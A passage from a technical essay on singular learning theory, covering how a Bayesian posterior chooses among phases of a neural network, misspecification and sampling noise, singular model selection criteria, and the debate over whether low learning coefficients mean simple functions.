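so when $m = 2$ the method gives too low a value, by an amount that shrinks only logarithmically.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the shortfall for the loss $u^2v^2$. A Gaussian of width $h$ keeps the samples near a chosen centre, and a scale $t$ plays the part of $n$. With $t = 10{,}000$ and $h = 2$, the correct target for $u^2v^2$ is 0.4296, even though $\lambda$ is exactly 0.5. A second method, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its average, has a target of 0.4246. When the Gaussian is centred on the crossing, the shortfall of the average-loss method is approximately

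$$\frac{1}{\log(16\,t\,h^4)-0.577}.$$

By this formula, halving the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.035 would require multiplying $t$ by about 1.4 million. The width $h$ appears in the formula because a wider neighbourhood includes more of each arm of the cross. Cai therefore treats $h$ as part of what the method measures at finite $t$.

In Cai's simulations, five runs of the variance method with a correction for noise averaged 0.431, with a spread of 0.096. The average agrees with the target of 0.4246, but the spread is larger than the gap between the target and 0.5, so the runs could not have distinguished the two. Even a precise value of 0.43 at a single $t$ would be ambiguous, because a phase with a smaller $\lambda$ and no crossing could also produce it. This ambiguity matters little when predicting the odds at a slightly larger sample size, since the estimate is close to the current slope.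 Over many orders of magnitude, however, treating 0.43 as a fixed exponent would overstate how fast the cross's odds against the line grow.

### Transitions in which complexity falls

So far the phase with the smaller $\lambda$ has gained posterior weight as data accumulate, but it may start with less than the other phase. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* distinguishes two kinds of transition. In Type A the loss falls and the learning coefficient rises, as in the two boxes. In Type B the loss stays the same and the learning coefficient falls, but the lower-order terms increase.

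Suppose a Type B transition leads from phase A to phase B, and again write $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta c$ for B's values minus A's. Now $\Delta\lambda$ is negative and $\Delta c$ is positive. If the multiplicities are equal, the local free energies are equal when $\Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c = 0$, which gives the critical sample size

$$n = e^{-\Delta c/\Delta\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ falls by 1 and the constant rises by 5, the switch comes at $e^5 \approx 148$.

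We can produce such a transition by removing the misfit of 0.02 from the box with one constrained weight, so that both kinds of box contain exact solutions, and making 24 copies of the box with three constrained weights. All the boxes are unit cubes with the same prior density. The odds in favour of the copies are $24\pi/n$, so together they hold most of the posterior until about $n = 75$, after which the simpler box does. The change is gradual, with the simpler box's share rising from 20 per cent at about $n = 19$ to 80 per cent at about $n = 302$.

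The critical sample size is very sensitive to $\Delta\lambda$. With the same rise of 5 in the constant, a fall of $1/2$ in $\lambda$ delays the switch to about 22,000 data points, and a fall of $1/4$ delays it to about 490 million. We found a difference of $1/4$ in the two-unit tanh network between the stretches where one unit is off and those where the units duplicate each other. So a phase with a slightly lower $\lambda$ may never be preferred at practical sample sizes if the constant favors the other phase.

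In a Type B transition, as in Type A, the phase with more posterior mass can predict worse, but the pattern is different. When both phases fit the truth, the expected prediction error within a phase is about $\lambda/n$, so the phase with the smaller coefficient predicts better both before and after the switch. In the boxes at $n = 50$, the error is about 0.03 in the copies and 0.01 in the simpler box, yet the copies have 60 per cent of the posterior. The lowest attainable loss is the same before and after the switch, so that loss alone would not reveal it. Once the simpler box is well ahead, it stays ahead, because it has no excess loss that would accumulate as $n$ grows.

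## When no weights reproduce the truth: misfit and sampling noise

Two phases that represent the same distribution fit every data set equally well. If their best distributions differ, at least one phase cannot represent the true distribution, and for each data set one phase fits better than the other, even when their population losses are equal.

### Misfit in a phase and misfit in the whole network

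Let $S$ be the entropy of the true distribution $q$, and let $p_k$ be the distribution at the best weights of phase $k$. The phase's loss is

$$L_k = S + D_k, \qquad D_k = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k).$$

The term $nS$ is the same for every phase and cancels in the odds, so the misfit raises the free energy of phase $k$ by an average of $nD_k$ nats.

A phase can contain no weights that reproduce the truth even when weights elsewhere in the network do. Box A, for example, had a misfit of 0.02, while box B fitted exactly. The whole network may also be unable to represent the truth, in which case $D_k$ is positive in every phase. This is the usual situation with real data if all models are wrong, which Watanabe's 2024 review describes as the premise statistics starts from.

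When no weights reproduce the truth, the posterior still favours the distributions closest to it. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest divergence from the truth. If there are several such points, the posterior may never converge to a fixed distribution over them, as Berk (1966) showed with an example in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*.

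### What the variance condition secures

The variance condition in Watanabe's free energy theorem can fail once the truth lies outside the model. Write $f(x,w) = \log\frac{p(x|w_0)}{p(x|w)}$ for the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and $w$. Its mean under the true distribution is the excess loss $K(w)$. The model has relatively finite variance if some constant $c$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)^2] \le c\,K(w) \quad\text{for every } w.$$

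Summed over $n$ data points, $f$ has mean $nK(w)$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{c\,nK(w)}$. This bound confines the noise to the constant term of the free energy. Dividing the noise by $\sqrt{K}$ gives 0/0 at the optimum, but under the condition, Watanabe can change coordinates so that $f$ equals $\sqrt K$, up to sign, times an analytic function. The rescaled noise then converges to a Gaussian process, even at singularities.

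For weights close to the optimum, the mean of $f$ under $p(x|w_0)$ is about half the mean of $f^2$, so if $p(x|w_0)$ is the truth, the condition holds with $c$ about 2. If the truth is a different distribution, the noise depends on how much $p(x|w)$ differs from $p(x|w_0)$, while the excess loss depends on how much worse $p(x|w)$ fits the truth. The noise can then be large even when the excess loss is small, because two distributions can differ a lot and still fit the truth almost equally badly.

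In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (2010), Watanabe requires the excess loss to be at least a constant multiple of the divergence of $p(x|w)$ from $p(x|w_0)$. He shows that regular cases also meet this requirement, but a case that is both singular and unrealizable may not. Some definitions of a singular model require relatively finite variance. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025), for example, calls a model singular only if it is not regular and has relatively finite variance.

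Watanabe's counterexample has one weight, $a$. The truth is a standard Gaussian in the plane, centred on the origin, and the model is a Gaussian of the same width centred on the point $(a, \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$. The squared distance of this point from the origin is $1 + a^4$, so the best weight is $a = 0$ and the excess loss is $a^4/2$. But moving the weight from zero to a small value $a$ also moves the centre sideways by $a$, which changes the log-likelihood of each data point by a random amount with standard deviation of about $|a|$. The variance of this change is therefore about $2/a^2$ times the excess loss, which is its mean size, and this ratio grows without bound as $a$ approaches zero.

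With $n$ data points, the misfit is $na^4/2$ and the noise is of order $\sqrt n\,|a|$. They balance when $a$ is of order $n^{-1/6}$, where both are of order $n^{1/3}$. The posterior therefore moves to whichever side the sample mean lies on, and the free energy falls below $nL_n(0)$ by order $n^{1/3}$. At $n = 10{,}000$, if the sample mean is one standard deviation to the side, this reduction is about 13 nats, while $\lambda\log n$ with $\lambda = 1/4$ is 2.3. Watanabe finds that the expected prediction loss approaches its limit at the rate $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$.

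The variance bound also fails when two different distributions fit the truth equally well. The log-likelihood ratio between them has mean zero, so under the bound its second moment would also be zero and the distributions would be the same. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives this proof. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists a unique best distribution and the variance bound as two conditions, but by this argument the variance bound implies uniqueness.

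This failure is easier to repair, because we can put the two distributions in separate phases. If the condition holds inside each phase, the formula for each local free energy remains valid, as long as it contains the empirical loss $L_n(w_k)$.

### The random term of order √n

The selection rule replaces that empirical loss with the population loss. For two phases A and B, with $\Delta\lambda$ again standing for B's learning coefficient minus A's, the log-odds before this replacement are

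$$\log\frac{P_B}{P_A} \approx n(L_A-L_B) + \sqrt{nV}\,\xi_n - \Delta\lambda\log n,$$

where $V$ is the variance of $\log p(X|w_B) - \log p(X|w_A)$ for one data point. By the central limit theorem, $\xi_n$ is approximately a standard normal variable. Noise that affects both phases equally cancels, and $V$ is zero only if the two distributions agree on the data the truth can produce.

In his 2024 review, Watanabe derives the rule for a truth outside the model. He writes each local free energy using the term $nL(w_k)$ and gives the error as order $\log\log n$. This error is accurate for the average over data sets. In a single data set, however, the difference between two local free energies can depart from its average by order $\sqrt n$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$.

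For example, suppose the truth is $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best distributions in two phases are $N(+1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$. Both have a misfit of 1/2. For a data point $x$, the difference in log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)^2 = 2x,$$

so the log-odds for the phase at $+1$ contain $2\sum_i x_i$. This sum has mean zero and standard deviation $2\sqrt n$.

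Suppose the phase at $+1$ has a learning coefficient larger by 4, as it would if eight more weights had to take exact values there. That phase has the higher posterior probability if the noise exceeds $4\log n$. The table leaves out other constant terms.

| $n$ | Complexity penalty | Standard deviation of the noise | Probability that the more complex phase leads | Data sets in which the leader has over 99% |
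|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 20 | 0.18 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 63 | 0.33 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 200 | 0.43 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 55.3 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 99.8% |

The learning coefficient matters less here as the amount of data grows. The probability that the more complex phase leads approaches one half, and the posterior nearly always puts almost all its mass on one phase, even though neither fits the truth better. If we keep adding data to one sample, the sum behaves as a random walk. It keeps crossing the penalty in both directions, so the leading phase keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals.

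The same thing happens in comparisons of separate models. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, toss a fair coin and compare two models that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. With 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of either model lies between 1 and 99 per cent in 27 per cent of data sets, but with a million tosses it does so in fewer than 1 per cent. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a similar pair of coins and notes that in larger models some bad distribution is much more likely to win by chance than if the model were correct. A network with many phases of nearly equal loss may have the same problem.

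Yang and Zhu leave open whether this behaviour is wrong. One could accept it as the correct result when no candidate is true, but they point out that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose averaging the posterior probabilities over many resampled datasets. The average is more stable, but it is no longer the posterior given the observed data.

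### When the learning coefficient still decides

For two phases with equal loss, the learning coefficient determines which has more posterior mass as long as $\Delta\lambda\log n$ is well above $\sqrt{nV}$. The range of $n$ where this holds depends on how different the two phases' distributions are.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculate the variance of the log-odds between two Gaussian regression models. The variance depends on the distance between the models' predictions, not directly on how wrong they are. But misfit still limits the variance, because two models equally far from the truth can be at most twice that distance apart. If both have misfit $D$ and the correct noise level, then $V \le 8D$. The two Gaussians above reach this bound, with $D = 1/2$ and $V = 4$, because they lie on opposite sides of the truth.

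With a misfit of 0.001 in both phases, $V$ would be at most 0.008. At $n = 10{,}000$, the noise would have a standard deviation of at most 9 nats, while the penalty for $\Delta\lambda = 4$ would be 37 nats, so the posterior would almost always favor the simpler phase. The standard deviation could not match the penalty until about $n = 320{,}000$. So when both phases fit closely, the learning coefficient can determine which one the posterior favors at realistic sample sizes, even though it loses its influence in the limit of large $n$.

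### The average free energy with two best distributions

Nagayasu and Watanabe derive the effect on the average free energy when finitely many different distributions share the lowest loss $L$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] = nL - \mu\sqrt n + \hat\lambda\log n - (\hat m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The negative term arises because the posterior favours whichever distribution happens to fit the sample best, and the lowest of several random losses is on average below their common mean. For two distributions, $\mu = \sqrt{V/2\pi}$, which is about 0.80 for the Gaussians at $\pm1$. At $n = 10{,}000$, this term alone lowers the average free energy by about 80 nats relative to $nL$.

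The coefficient $\hat\lambda$ is an average of the phases' learning coefficients, weighted by the probability that each phase fits the sample best. In our example each phase fits best half the time, so $\hat\lambda$ is 2 above the smaller coefficient. If the phases represented the same distribution, the smaller coefficient alone would determine the free energy.

The researchers tested the formula on a network with a single sigmoid unit, a smooth step whose output rises from 0 to 1. The true function rises from 0 to 1, stays level and then falls back to 0. One unit can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so there are two optima, with incoming weights 5.13 and −5.13 and the same bias. The researchers averaged the free energy over at least 10,000 data sets at each of six sample sizes, from 100 to 600. The difference between this average and the formula stayed roughly constant, which is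 consistent with an $O(1)$ remainder. Both phases have $\lambda = 1$, so the experiment supports the $\sqrt n$ term but does not test the averaging of different coefficients. The prior printed in the paper excludes negative incoming weights, and therefore one of the two optima, but this is presumably a misprint.

If the expected prediction loss has a large-sample expansion, it is $L - \mu/(2\sqrt n)$, slightly below the loss of either phase. The gain must come from data sets for which neither phase dominates the posterior, because both phases have the same loss on new data and choosing one of them cannot help. Such data sets become rarer in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which matches the formula. An equal mixture of the Gaussians at $\pm1$ has a misfit of about 0.13, compared with 0.5 for either alone. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead attribute the gain to the posterior's ability to select the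 distribution nearest to the data.

### Unequal losses

When the losses differ, the gap contributes an amount proportional to $n$, which exceeds the noise once $n$ is well above $V/(L_A-L_B)^2$. A small loss gap between very different distributions can therefore require a large $n$ to detect.

In Yang and Zhu's coin example, the risk of strongly favouring the worse model depends heavily on how much the two models' distributions differ. With a fair coin, a model with a 0.42 chance of heads is less wrong than one with 0.6, by 0.0074 nats per toss. Yet in 14.8 per cent of data sets with 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets more than 99 per cent of the posterior. The chance of such a result stays above 1 per cent until $n = 11{,}611$. Models with 0.42 and 0.4 have the same gap, but both are wrong in the same direction, and Yang and Zhu find no such errors. The ratio $V/(L_A-L_B)^2$ is about 2,400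 in the first comparison and 31 in the second.

To add noise to the two boxes, suppose they describe a Gaussian regression with fixed inputs, and box B contains the truth. The leading part of the variance that Oelrich and colleagues derive is $2n$ times the loss gap. With a gap of 0.02 and $n = 210$, this is 8.4, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 nats. Fitting the weights adds a smaller amount to the variance, equal to half the number of fitted dimensions that the two models do not share. If that number is two, the standard deviation rises to 3.1 nats. The table uses only the leading part.

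| $n$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of B without noise | With noise one standard deviation against or for B | Data sets in which B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 19% | 3% or 63% | 23% |
| 210 | 2.9 | 50% | 5% or 95% | 50% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 96% | 30% or 99.9% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% in both cases | 99% |

The switch point of 210 therefore holds only for a typical data set. If the noise stays one standard deviation in B's favour, the switch comes near $n = 72$, and if it stays one standard deviation against B, near $n = 466$. In actual data the noise changes as points arrive, so the favoured region may also change several times.

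When one phase contains the truth, $V$ shrinks with the gap, so a smaller gap gives a proportionally narrower spread. With a gap of 0.0002, the corresponding range is about 29,000 to 79,000. At the switch, $n$ times the gap is roughly $\Delta\lambda\log n$, so the noise is only about $\sqrt{2\Delta\lambda\log n}$. If neither phase contains the truth, $V$ need not shrink with the gap, and the noise can be far larger than the terms in the selection rule.

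Oelrich and colleagues show this effect in a set of nine macroeconomic models. The original analysis gave one of them a posterior probability of 0.99. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, some model exceeded 0.99 in 35 per cent of the replicates, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. A near-certain posterior for one phase of a network could depend just as much on the particular sample, and the posterior from a single data set would not show this.

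### Why a deep network may never reach a regular optimum

Watanabe claims in *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* that a deep network jumps repeatedly between singularities and never reaches a regular parameter, even with a huge data set. A regular parameter here is an isolated optimum where every small change in the weights has a detectable effect. The jumps occur in the posterior as the sample grows, not during a training run.

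If the truth is too complicated for the network, each further unit can remove some of the remaining misfit, but usually less than the one before. By the selection rule, the posterior therefore moves through successively larger subnetworks as $n$ grows. Units whose benefit does not yet outweigh their complexity penalty remain unused, which keeps the weights singular.

A made-up example shows how slow this can be. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and the $k$th unit lowers the loss by $1/k^3$ and adds 1 to the learning coefficient. Ignoring noise and constant terms, the posterior uses the $k$th unit when $1/k^3$ exceeds $(\log n)/n$. With a million data points it uses 41 units, and using all 1,000 takes about 24 billion data points. At any smaller sample size, the posterior favours a singular phase.

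This argument applies to attainable sample sizes, since a fixed network can reach a regular optimum in the limit of infinite data. For example, Nagayasu and Watanabe's sigmoid unit has two regular optima, and with enough data its posterior concentrates near one or the other. The claim is also trivially true of some architectures, such as ReLU networks, which have no regular parameters at any sample size because their units have a rescaling symmetry.

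Watanabe's 2024 review also reports that the rank of the Hessian near the weights found by training a deep network is generally far below the number of weights. This agrees with the claim, but it is evidence about where training ends, not about where the posterior has its mass. The claim also doesn't imply that jumps happen in an orderly sequence. When no phase reproduces the truth and several have nearly the same loss, sampling noise can make a jump happen earlier or later, or reverse it.

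## How this differs from choosing between separate models

Statisticians have long chosen between separately specified models, such as networks with one, two and three hidden units, by trading fit against complexity. Chen and colleagues present internal model selection as the same principle applied to regions of a single parameter space. The calculation is the same, but a solution can have a very different complexity penalty as a region of a larger model than as a separate model.

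### Comparing separate models

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, set out the standard Bayesian procedure. The analyst lists candidate models $\mathcal M_1, \mathcal M_2, \dots$ and gives each a prior probability $P(\mathcal M_i)$. Each model also has a prior over its own weights, which integrates to one. If $F^{(i)}$ is the free energy of model $i$, its posterior probability is

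$$P(\mathcal M_i\,|\,\text{data}) = \frac{P(\mathcal M_i)\,e^{-F^{(i)}}}{\sum_j P(\mathcal M_j)\,e^{-F^{(j)}}}.$$

Free energies are hard to compute, so many analysts replace them with BIC. They may then keep only the model with the best score, or average the predictions of all the models, weighted by posterior probability.

We can describe internal selection in the same way by treating each phase as a model. If we use the rescaled prior within phase $k$ as that model's prior and the prior mass $V_k$ as its prior probability, the formula gives the phase's exact share of the posterior. In practice, internal selection differs from choosing between separate models in where the candidates and their prior odds come from.

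For separate models, the analyst chooses the prior odds, which Drton and Plummer set equal by default. Inside one network, the prior over the weights determines the prior odds between phases, and the analyst may not know them.

Choosing between separate models also requires a list of candidates, and a model missing from the list cannot be chosen. The posterior divides among the phases of one network without anyone listing them first, and Watanabe says that it chooses the best local region "automatically". A solution that nobody anticipated can therefore receive most of the posterior, though someone still has to identify it afterwards.

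The losing phases also still affect predictions, because the posterior averages over every phase. An analyst with separate models can discard the losers. In the two-box example, discarding the loser would make predictions slightly worse at $n = 100$ but slightly better at $n = 400$, when the leading box is also the better predictor.

The two kinds of selection can happen together. When an analyst compares a one-unit network with a three-unit network, the free energy of the larger network depends on which of its phases best balances fit to the data against complexity.

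### The same rank in networks of different width

A linear network with one hidden layer shows how much the penalties differ. It computes $BAx$, where the matrix $A$ maps the five inputs in $x$ to $H$ hidden units and $B$ maps the hidden units to five outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced rank regression because $BA$ has rank at most $H$. The rank is the number of independent components in the map from inputs to outputs.

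Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the learning coefficients of this model in 2005, and Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce the formula. If the true matrix has rank $r \le H$ and $H + r$ is an even number below 10, it gives

$$\lambda = \frac{25}{2} - \frac{(10-H-r)^2}{8}, \qquad m = 1.$$

If $H + r$ is odd and below 10, we add $1/8$ to $\lambda$, and $m$ is 2. If $H + r$ is 10 or more, $\lambda$ is 12.5 and $m$ is 1.

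| True rank | $\lambda$ with 1 unit | With 2 units | With 3 units | With 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | – | 8 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | – | – | 10.5 | 12.5 |

Suppose we want to know whether the data justify a rank-3 solution over a rank-1 solution. From a one-unit network to a separate three-unit network, the penalty rises from $4.5\log n$ to $10.5\log n$, a difference of $6\log n$, or 41 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. Inside the three-unit network, the penalty rises from $8\log n$ to $10.5\log n$, a difference of $2.5\log n$, or 17 nats. By these leading terms, an improvement in fit worth 30 nats would favour rank 3 inside the larger network but rank 1 in the comparison of separate networks.

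### What idle units cost

The free energy of a rank-1 function is $3.5\log n$ higher in the three-unit network than in the one-unit network because two of the three units are unneeded, and their weights must take values that leave the output unchanged.

We can calculate directly how much one spare unit adds to the learning coefficient. The unit that fits the true component can absorb some of the spare unit's contribution, which leaves four incoming weights $a$ and four outgoing weights $b$ that matter. The spare unit adds an excess loss proportional to $\|a\|^2\|b\|^2$, which is small if either group is close to zero. Four weights must therefore be nearly zero, which raises the coefficient by $4/2 = 2$, from 4.5 to 6.5. The multiplicity is 2 because either group can vanish.

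Two spare units add 3.5 instead of 4. One can have zero outgoing weights and the other zero incoming weights, which makes eight zero weights. But the data constrain only seven directions, because we can change both groups of weights together so that the two units' contributions cancel exactly.

The prior also helps explain the extra penalty. A one-unit network puts all its prior probability on matrices of rank at most 1. In a three-unit network with a continuous prior, those matrices have probability zero, so the prior probability around a rank-1 solution comes entirely from other matrices close to it. At $n = 1{,}000$, weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the best have a prior probability of order $10^{-13.5}$ in the one-unit network and $10^{-24}$ in the three-unit network, ignoring constant factors.

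This is also why the larger network adopts extra structure on less evidence. It already incurs a penalty of $3.5\log n$ for keeping two units idle. Using them to fit two more components raises that penalty to $6\log n$, an increase of $2.5\log n$. The one-unit network has no idle units, so moving from it to the three-unit network adds the full $6\log n$.

With ten hidden units, the learning coefficient is 12.5 for every true rank from 0 to 5, the same as in ordinary regression with 25 free coefficients. The $\log n$ term therefore gives low-rank solutions no advantage, and any preference for them has to come from the constant terms.

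### Components too weak to detect

The figure of 17 nats depends on treating the rank-1 solution as a phase with its own penalty of $8\log n$. But if the truth has rank 3, the rank-1 weights in the three-unit network form a saddle. In that case, 8 is an effective coefficient that applies only while the missing components are too weak to detect.

A two-unit network shows what happens as a component becomes detectable. Suppose the truth has one strong component, which the first unit fits, and one weak component. Leaving out the weak one raises the loss by $D$ nats per data point. We assume a flat prior and no sampling noise, with $D$ very small and $n$ large enough that $nD$ is moderate.

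If the spare unit's outgoing weights point at an angle $\theta$ to the missing component, the best incoming weights remove a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the misfit. Compared with leaving the component out, the marginal likelihood rises by a factor equal to the average of $e^{nD\cos^2\theta}$ over all directions in four dimensions. The logarithm of that average is the net gain in the table, and the penalty is $nD$ minus the net gain.

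| Misfit from leaving the component out, $nD$ | Penalty for fitting it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The net gain is positive at every sample size, so there is no threshold below which the component is rejected. The penalty eventually grows as $1.5\log(nD)$, whereas the difference between the learning coefficients in the table, $8 - 6.5$, suggests $1.5\log n$. With a million data points and $nD = 10$, the penalty is about 4 nats, compared with 21 for $1.5\log n$.

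The figures of 41 and 17 nats therefore understate the contrast when the extra components are weak. A comparison of separate networks has a real threshold because a one-unit network cannot represent a second component, whereas a network with a spare unit starts to use that component as soon as it is detectable in the data.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that Watanabe's formula could have a very large error at finite $n$ in a high-dimensional network.

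### Estimating the penalty when the truth is unknown

To compare separate networks with the correct penalties, an analyst needs to know the true rank, which is what the comparison is supposed to find. Drton and Plummer call this a paradox of circular reasoning.

BIC avoids needing to know the true rank by setting the coefficient to half the dimension of the set of matrices that a network can represent. For three units this gives 10.5, which is 2.5 too high if the true rank is 1. Drton and Plummer suggest that such overpenalisation explains why BIC tended to choose ranks that were too low in simulation studies.

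They also demonstrated the dependence on the true distribution in a mixture of two normal distributions. Using the same model and prior throughout, they computed the marginal likelihood for 200 simulated data sets at each of six sample sizes between 50 and 100. When the data came from two well-separated components, the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the log likelihood of the true distribution, fell by 1.49 for each unit increase in $\log n$, close to the theoretical coefficient of 1.5. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it fell by 0.81, compared with a theoretical 0.75.

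Estimating the truth first and then looking up its learning coefficient does not solve the problem. Even a very weak second component changes the coefficient abruptly, and an estimated matrix will almost always contain one.

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC instead averages over the submodels that might contain the truth. For each model, it computes an approximate marginal likelihood for every such submodel and weights it by that submodel's own score. The weights are themselves scores, so the calculation starts with the smallest model, whose score is known because it has no smaller submodels. Each larger model's score then follows from a quadratic equation with one positive solution.

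For the one-unit and two-unit networks at $n = 1{,}000$, with equal prior odds and no other candidates, BIC requires the second unit to improve the maximum log-likelihood by $3.5\log n$, or 24.2 nats. Singular BIC requires 12.6 nats. If the improvement is 20 nats, BIC favours one unit by about 4 nats and singular BIC favours two units by about 4. The second margin is not 7.4 nats because the singular BIC penalty rises towards the BIC penalty as the evidence for the second unit grows.

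Robert and Rousseau (2016) point out in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* that this method requires knowing the learning coefficients and multiplicities in advance, which limits the problems it can handle. They also find it puzzling to invoke Bayesian principles for something that is at best an approximation.

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) can be computed without knowing each model's learning coefficient $\lambda$. It averages $nL_n(w)$ over a flatter posterior, obtained by raising the likelihood to the power $1/\log n$. This posterior behaves roughly as if it had only $n/\log n$ data points, so its average excess loss is about $\lambda(\log n)/n$. Multiplying by $n$ gives the penalty $\lambda\log n$.

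WBIC has a random error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is larger than that of the free energy formula. Liu and Suzuki propose a criterion that avoids this error when $\lambda$ is known. They also report that WBIC is unstable. In one of their mixture experiments, it correctly chose two components with the power $1/\log n$, but chose three when they made the power ten times as large. The second result is weak evidence against WBIC, because the larger power cuts the penalty to a tenth of its proper size. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) combines the two approaches by putting estimated coefficients into singular BIC. In reduced rank regression, this performed about as well as using the exact coefficients, and both did better than WBIC.

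Internal selection needs none of these approximations, because the posterior already contains the exact integrals. But predicting which phase will have the most posterior mass still requires the coefficients.

### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

The linear network shows that $\lambda$ depends on the architecture as well as on the function. Joar Skalse uses this in *my criticism of singular learning theory* to argue that the theory cannot explain why neural networks predict well on new data, because nothing in it connects a low learning coefficient with functions that people would consider simple or likely to be correct.

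His example is a polynomial with 15 weights:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit the single data point $(1,1)$. Skalse thinks the constant function is the best guess, but says that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient because more of the surrounding weights can vary without changing the function.

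The details of this example are wrong. If the data cover a range of inputs, each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$, whether or not its true value is zero. Watanabe's rules for sums and products then give $\lambda = 5/2$ for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs, from 7 for the constant function to 11 for $x^4$, so the formula still favours $x^4$, but only through the $\log\log n$ term.

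The models $\theta_1x^4 + \theta_2^3$ and $\theta_1^3x^4 + \theta_2$ can represent exactly the same functions. In the first, the learning coefficient is $2/3$ if the truth is $x^4$ and 1 if the truth is the constant function 1. In the second, these values are reversed.

The parameterisation affects the posterior even where $\lambda$ is the same for every solution. Suppose that all the data are at $x = 1$, where the true value is 1, and that both weights have a uniform prior between 0 and 1. In the first model, every pair of weights with $\theta_1 + \theta_2^3 = 1$ fits, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$ everywhere on this curve. As data accumulate, the posterior becomes uniform in $\theta_2$. About 46 per cent of the posterior probability is then on functions with a constant term below 0.1, which are nearly $x^4$, and only 3.5 per cent is on functions with a constant term above 0.9. Cubing $\theta_1$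 instead of $\theta_2$ swaps the two percentages.

The preference comes from a prior over functions. If we use the constant term as the coordinate in the first model, the uniform prior on $\theta_2$ becomes a density proportional to the constant term to the power $-2/3$, which is infinite at zero. An analyst comparing separate models can state a preference between functions explicitly, as prior odds, but in a network part of that preference comes from how the weights produce the function.

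Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Skalse that the learning coefficient already takes the parameterisation into account, and that it determines the expected prediction error, which is $\lambda/n$ when the model contains the truth. This is correct, so the theory does make predictions about generalisation. But the error is small only if the true function has a low coefficient in that architecture, and this is the assumption Skalse wants someone to justify.

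Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the toy-model study with Chen and colleagues, replied that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine weights that are already almost right, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. He separated the question of how a model with far more weights than it needs can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in fact do so on natural data. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to answering the first but not the second, which requires facts about neural networks in particular. He also accepted that some popular accounts could mislead readers about this, and saw the theory's main value in explaining phase transitions.

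Another commenter argued that the theory does give networks a bias towards simple functions. If a three-unit network generated the data, a four-unit network can fit them with one unit to spare, so its learning coefficient is lower than if it needed all four. This partly holds in the linear network. With three units, the coefficient is 8 for a rank-1 truth and 10.5 for a rank-3 truth, but with ten units the two are equal. Skalse replied that the argument assumes small networks describe the world well.

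Other defenders said that only relative learning coefficients matter within an architecture, so symmetries present at every setting of the weights don't affect the comparison. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* similarly calls these generic symmetries the uninteresting part of $\lambda$. This reply answers examples that add the same amount to every function's coefficient, but not the cubed-weight example, which reverses the order of two functions without adding any symmetry.

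Carroll, whose introductory post Skalse had criticised, called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected learning coefficients to correlate reasonably well with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed with both points but still objected that this correlation is a fact about neural networks that the theorems do not establish.

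## How well the formula predicts real posteriors

Chen and colleagues tested the selection rule directly on the toy model of superposition. They calculated the local free energies, drew weights from the network's actual posterior at several sample sizes, and counted how many landed in each phase. This was feasible because the model's 18 weights are few enough to sample and its losses can be calculated exactly. The 2025 and 2026 studies discussed below follow training runs instead.

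### Pentagons and hexagons

The network has to reproduce six input numbers after passing them through two hidden dimensions. Each input has one non-zero number, which is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, or features, and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network has a two-dimensional vector $W_i$ and a bias $b_i$ for each feature $i$. When feature $j$ has value $\mu$, output $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_i)$.

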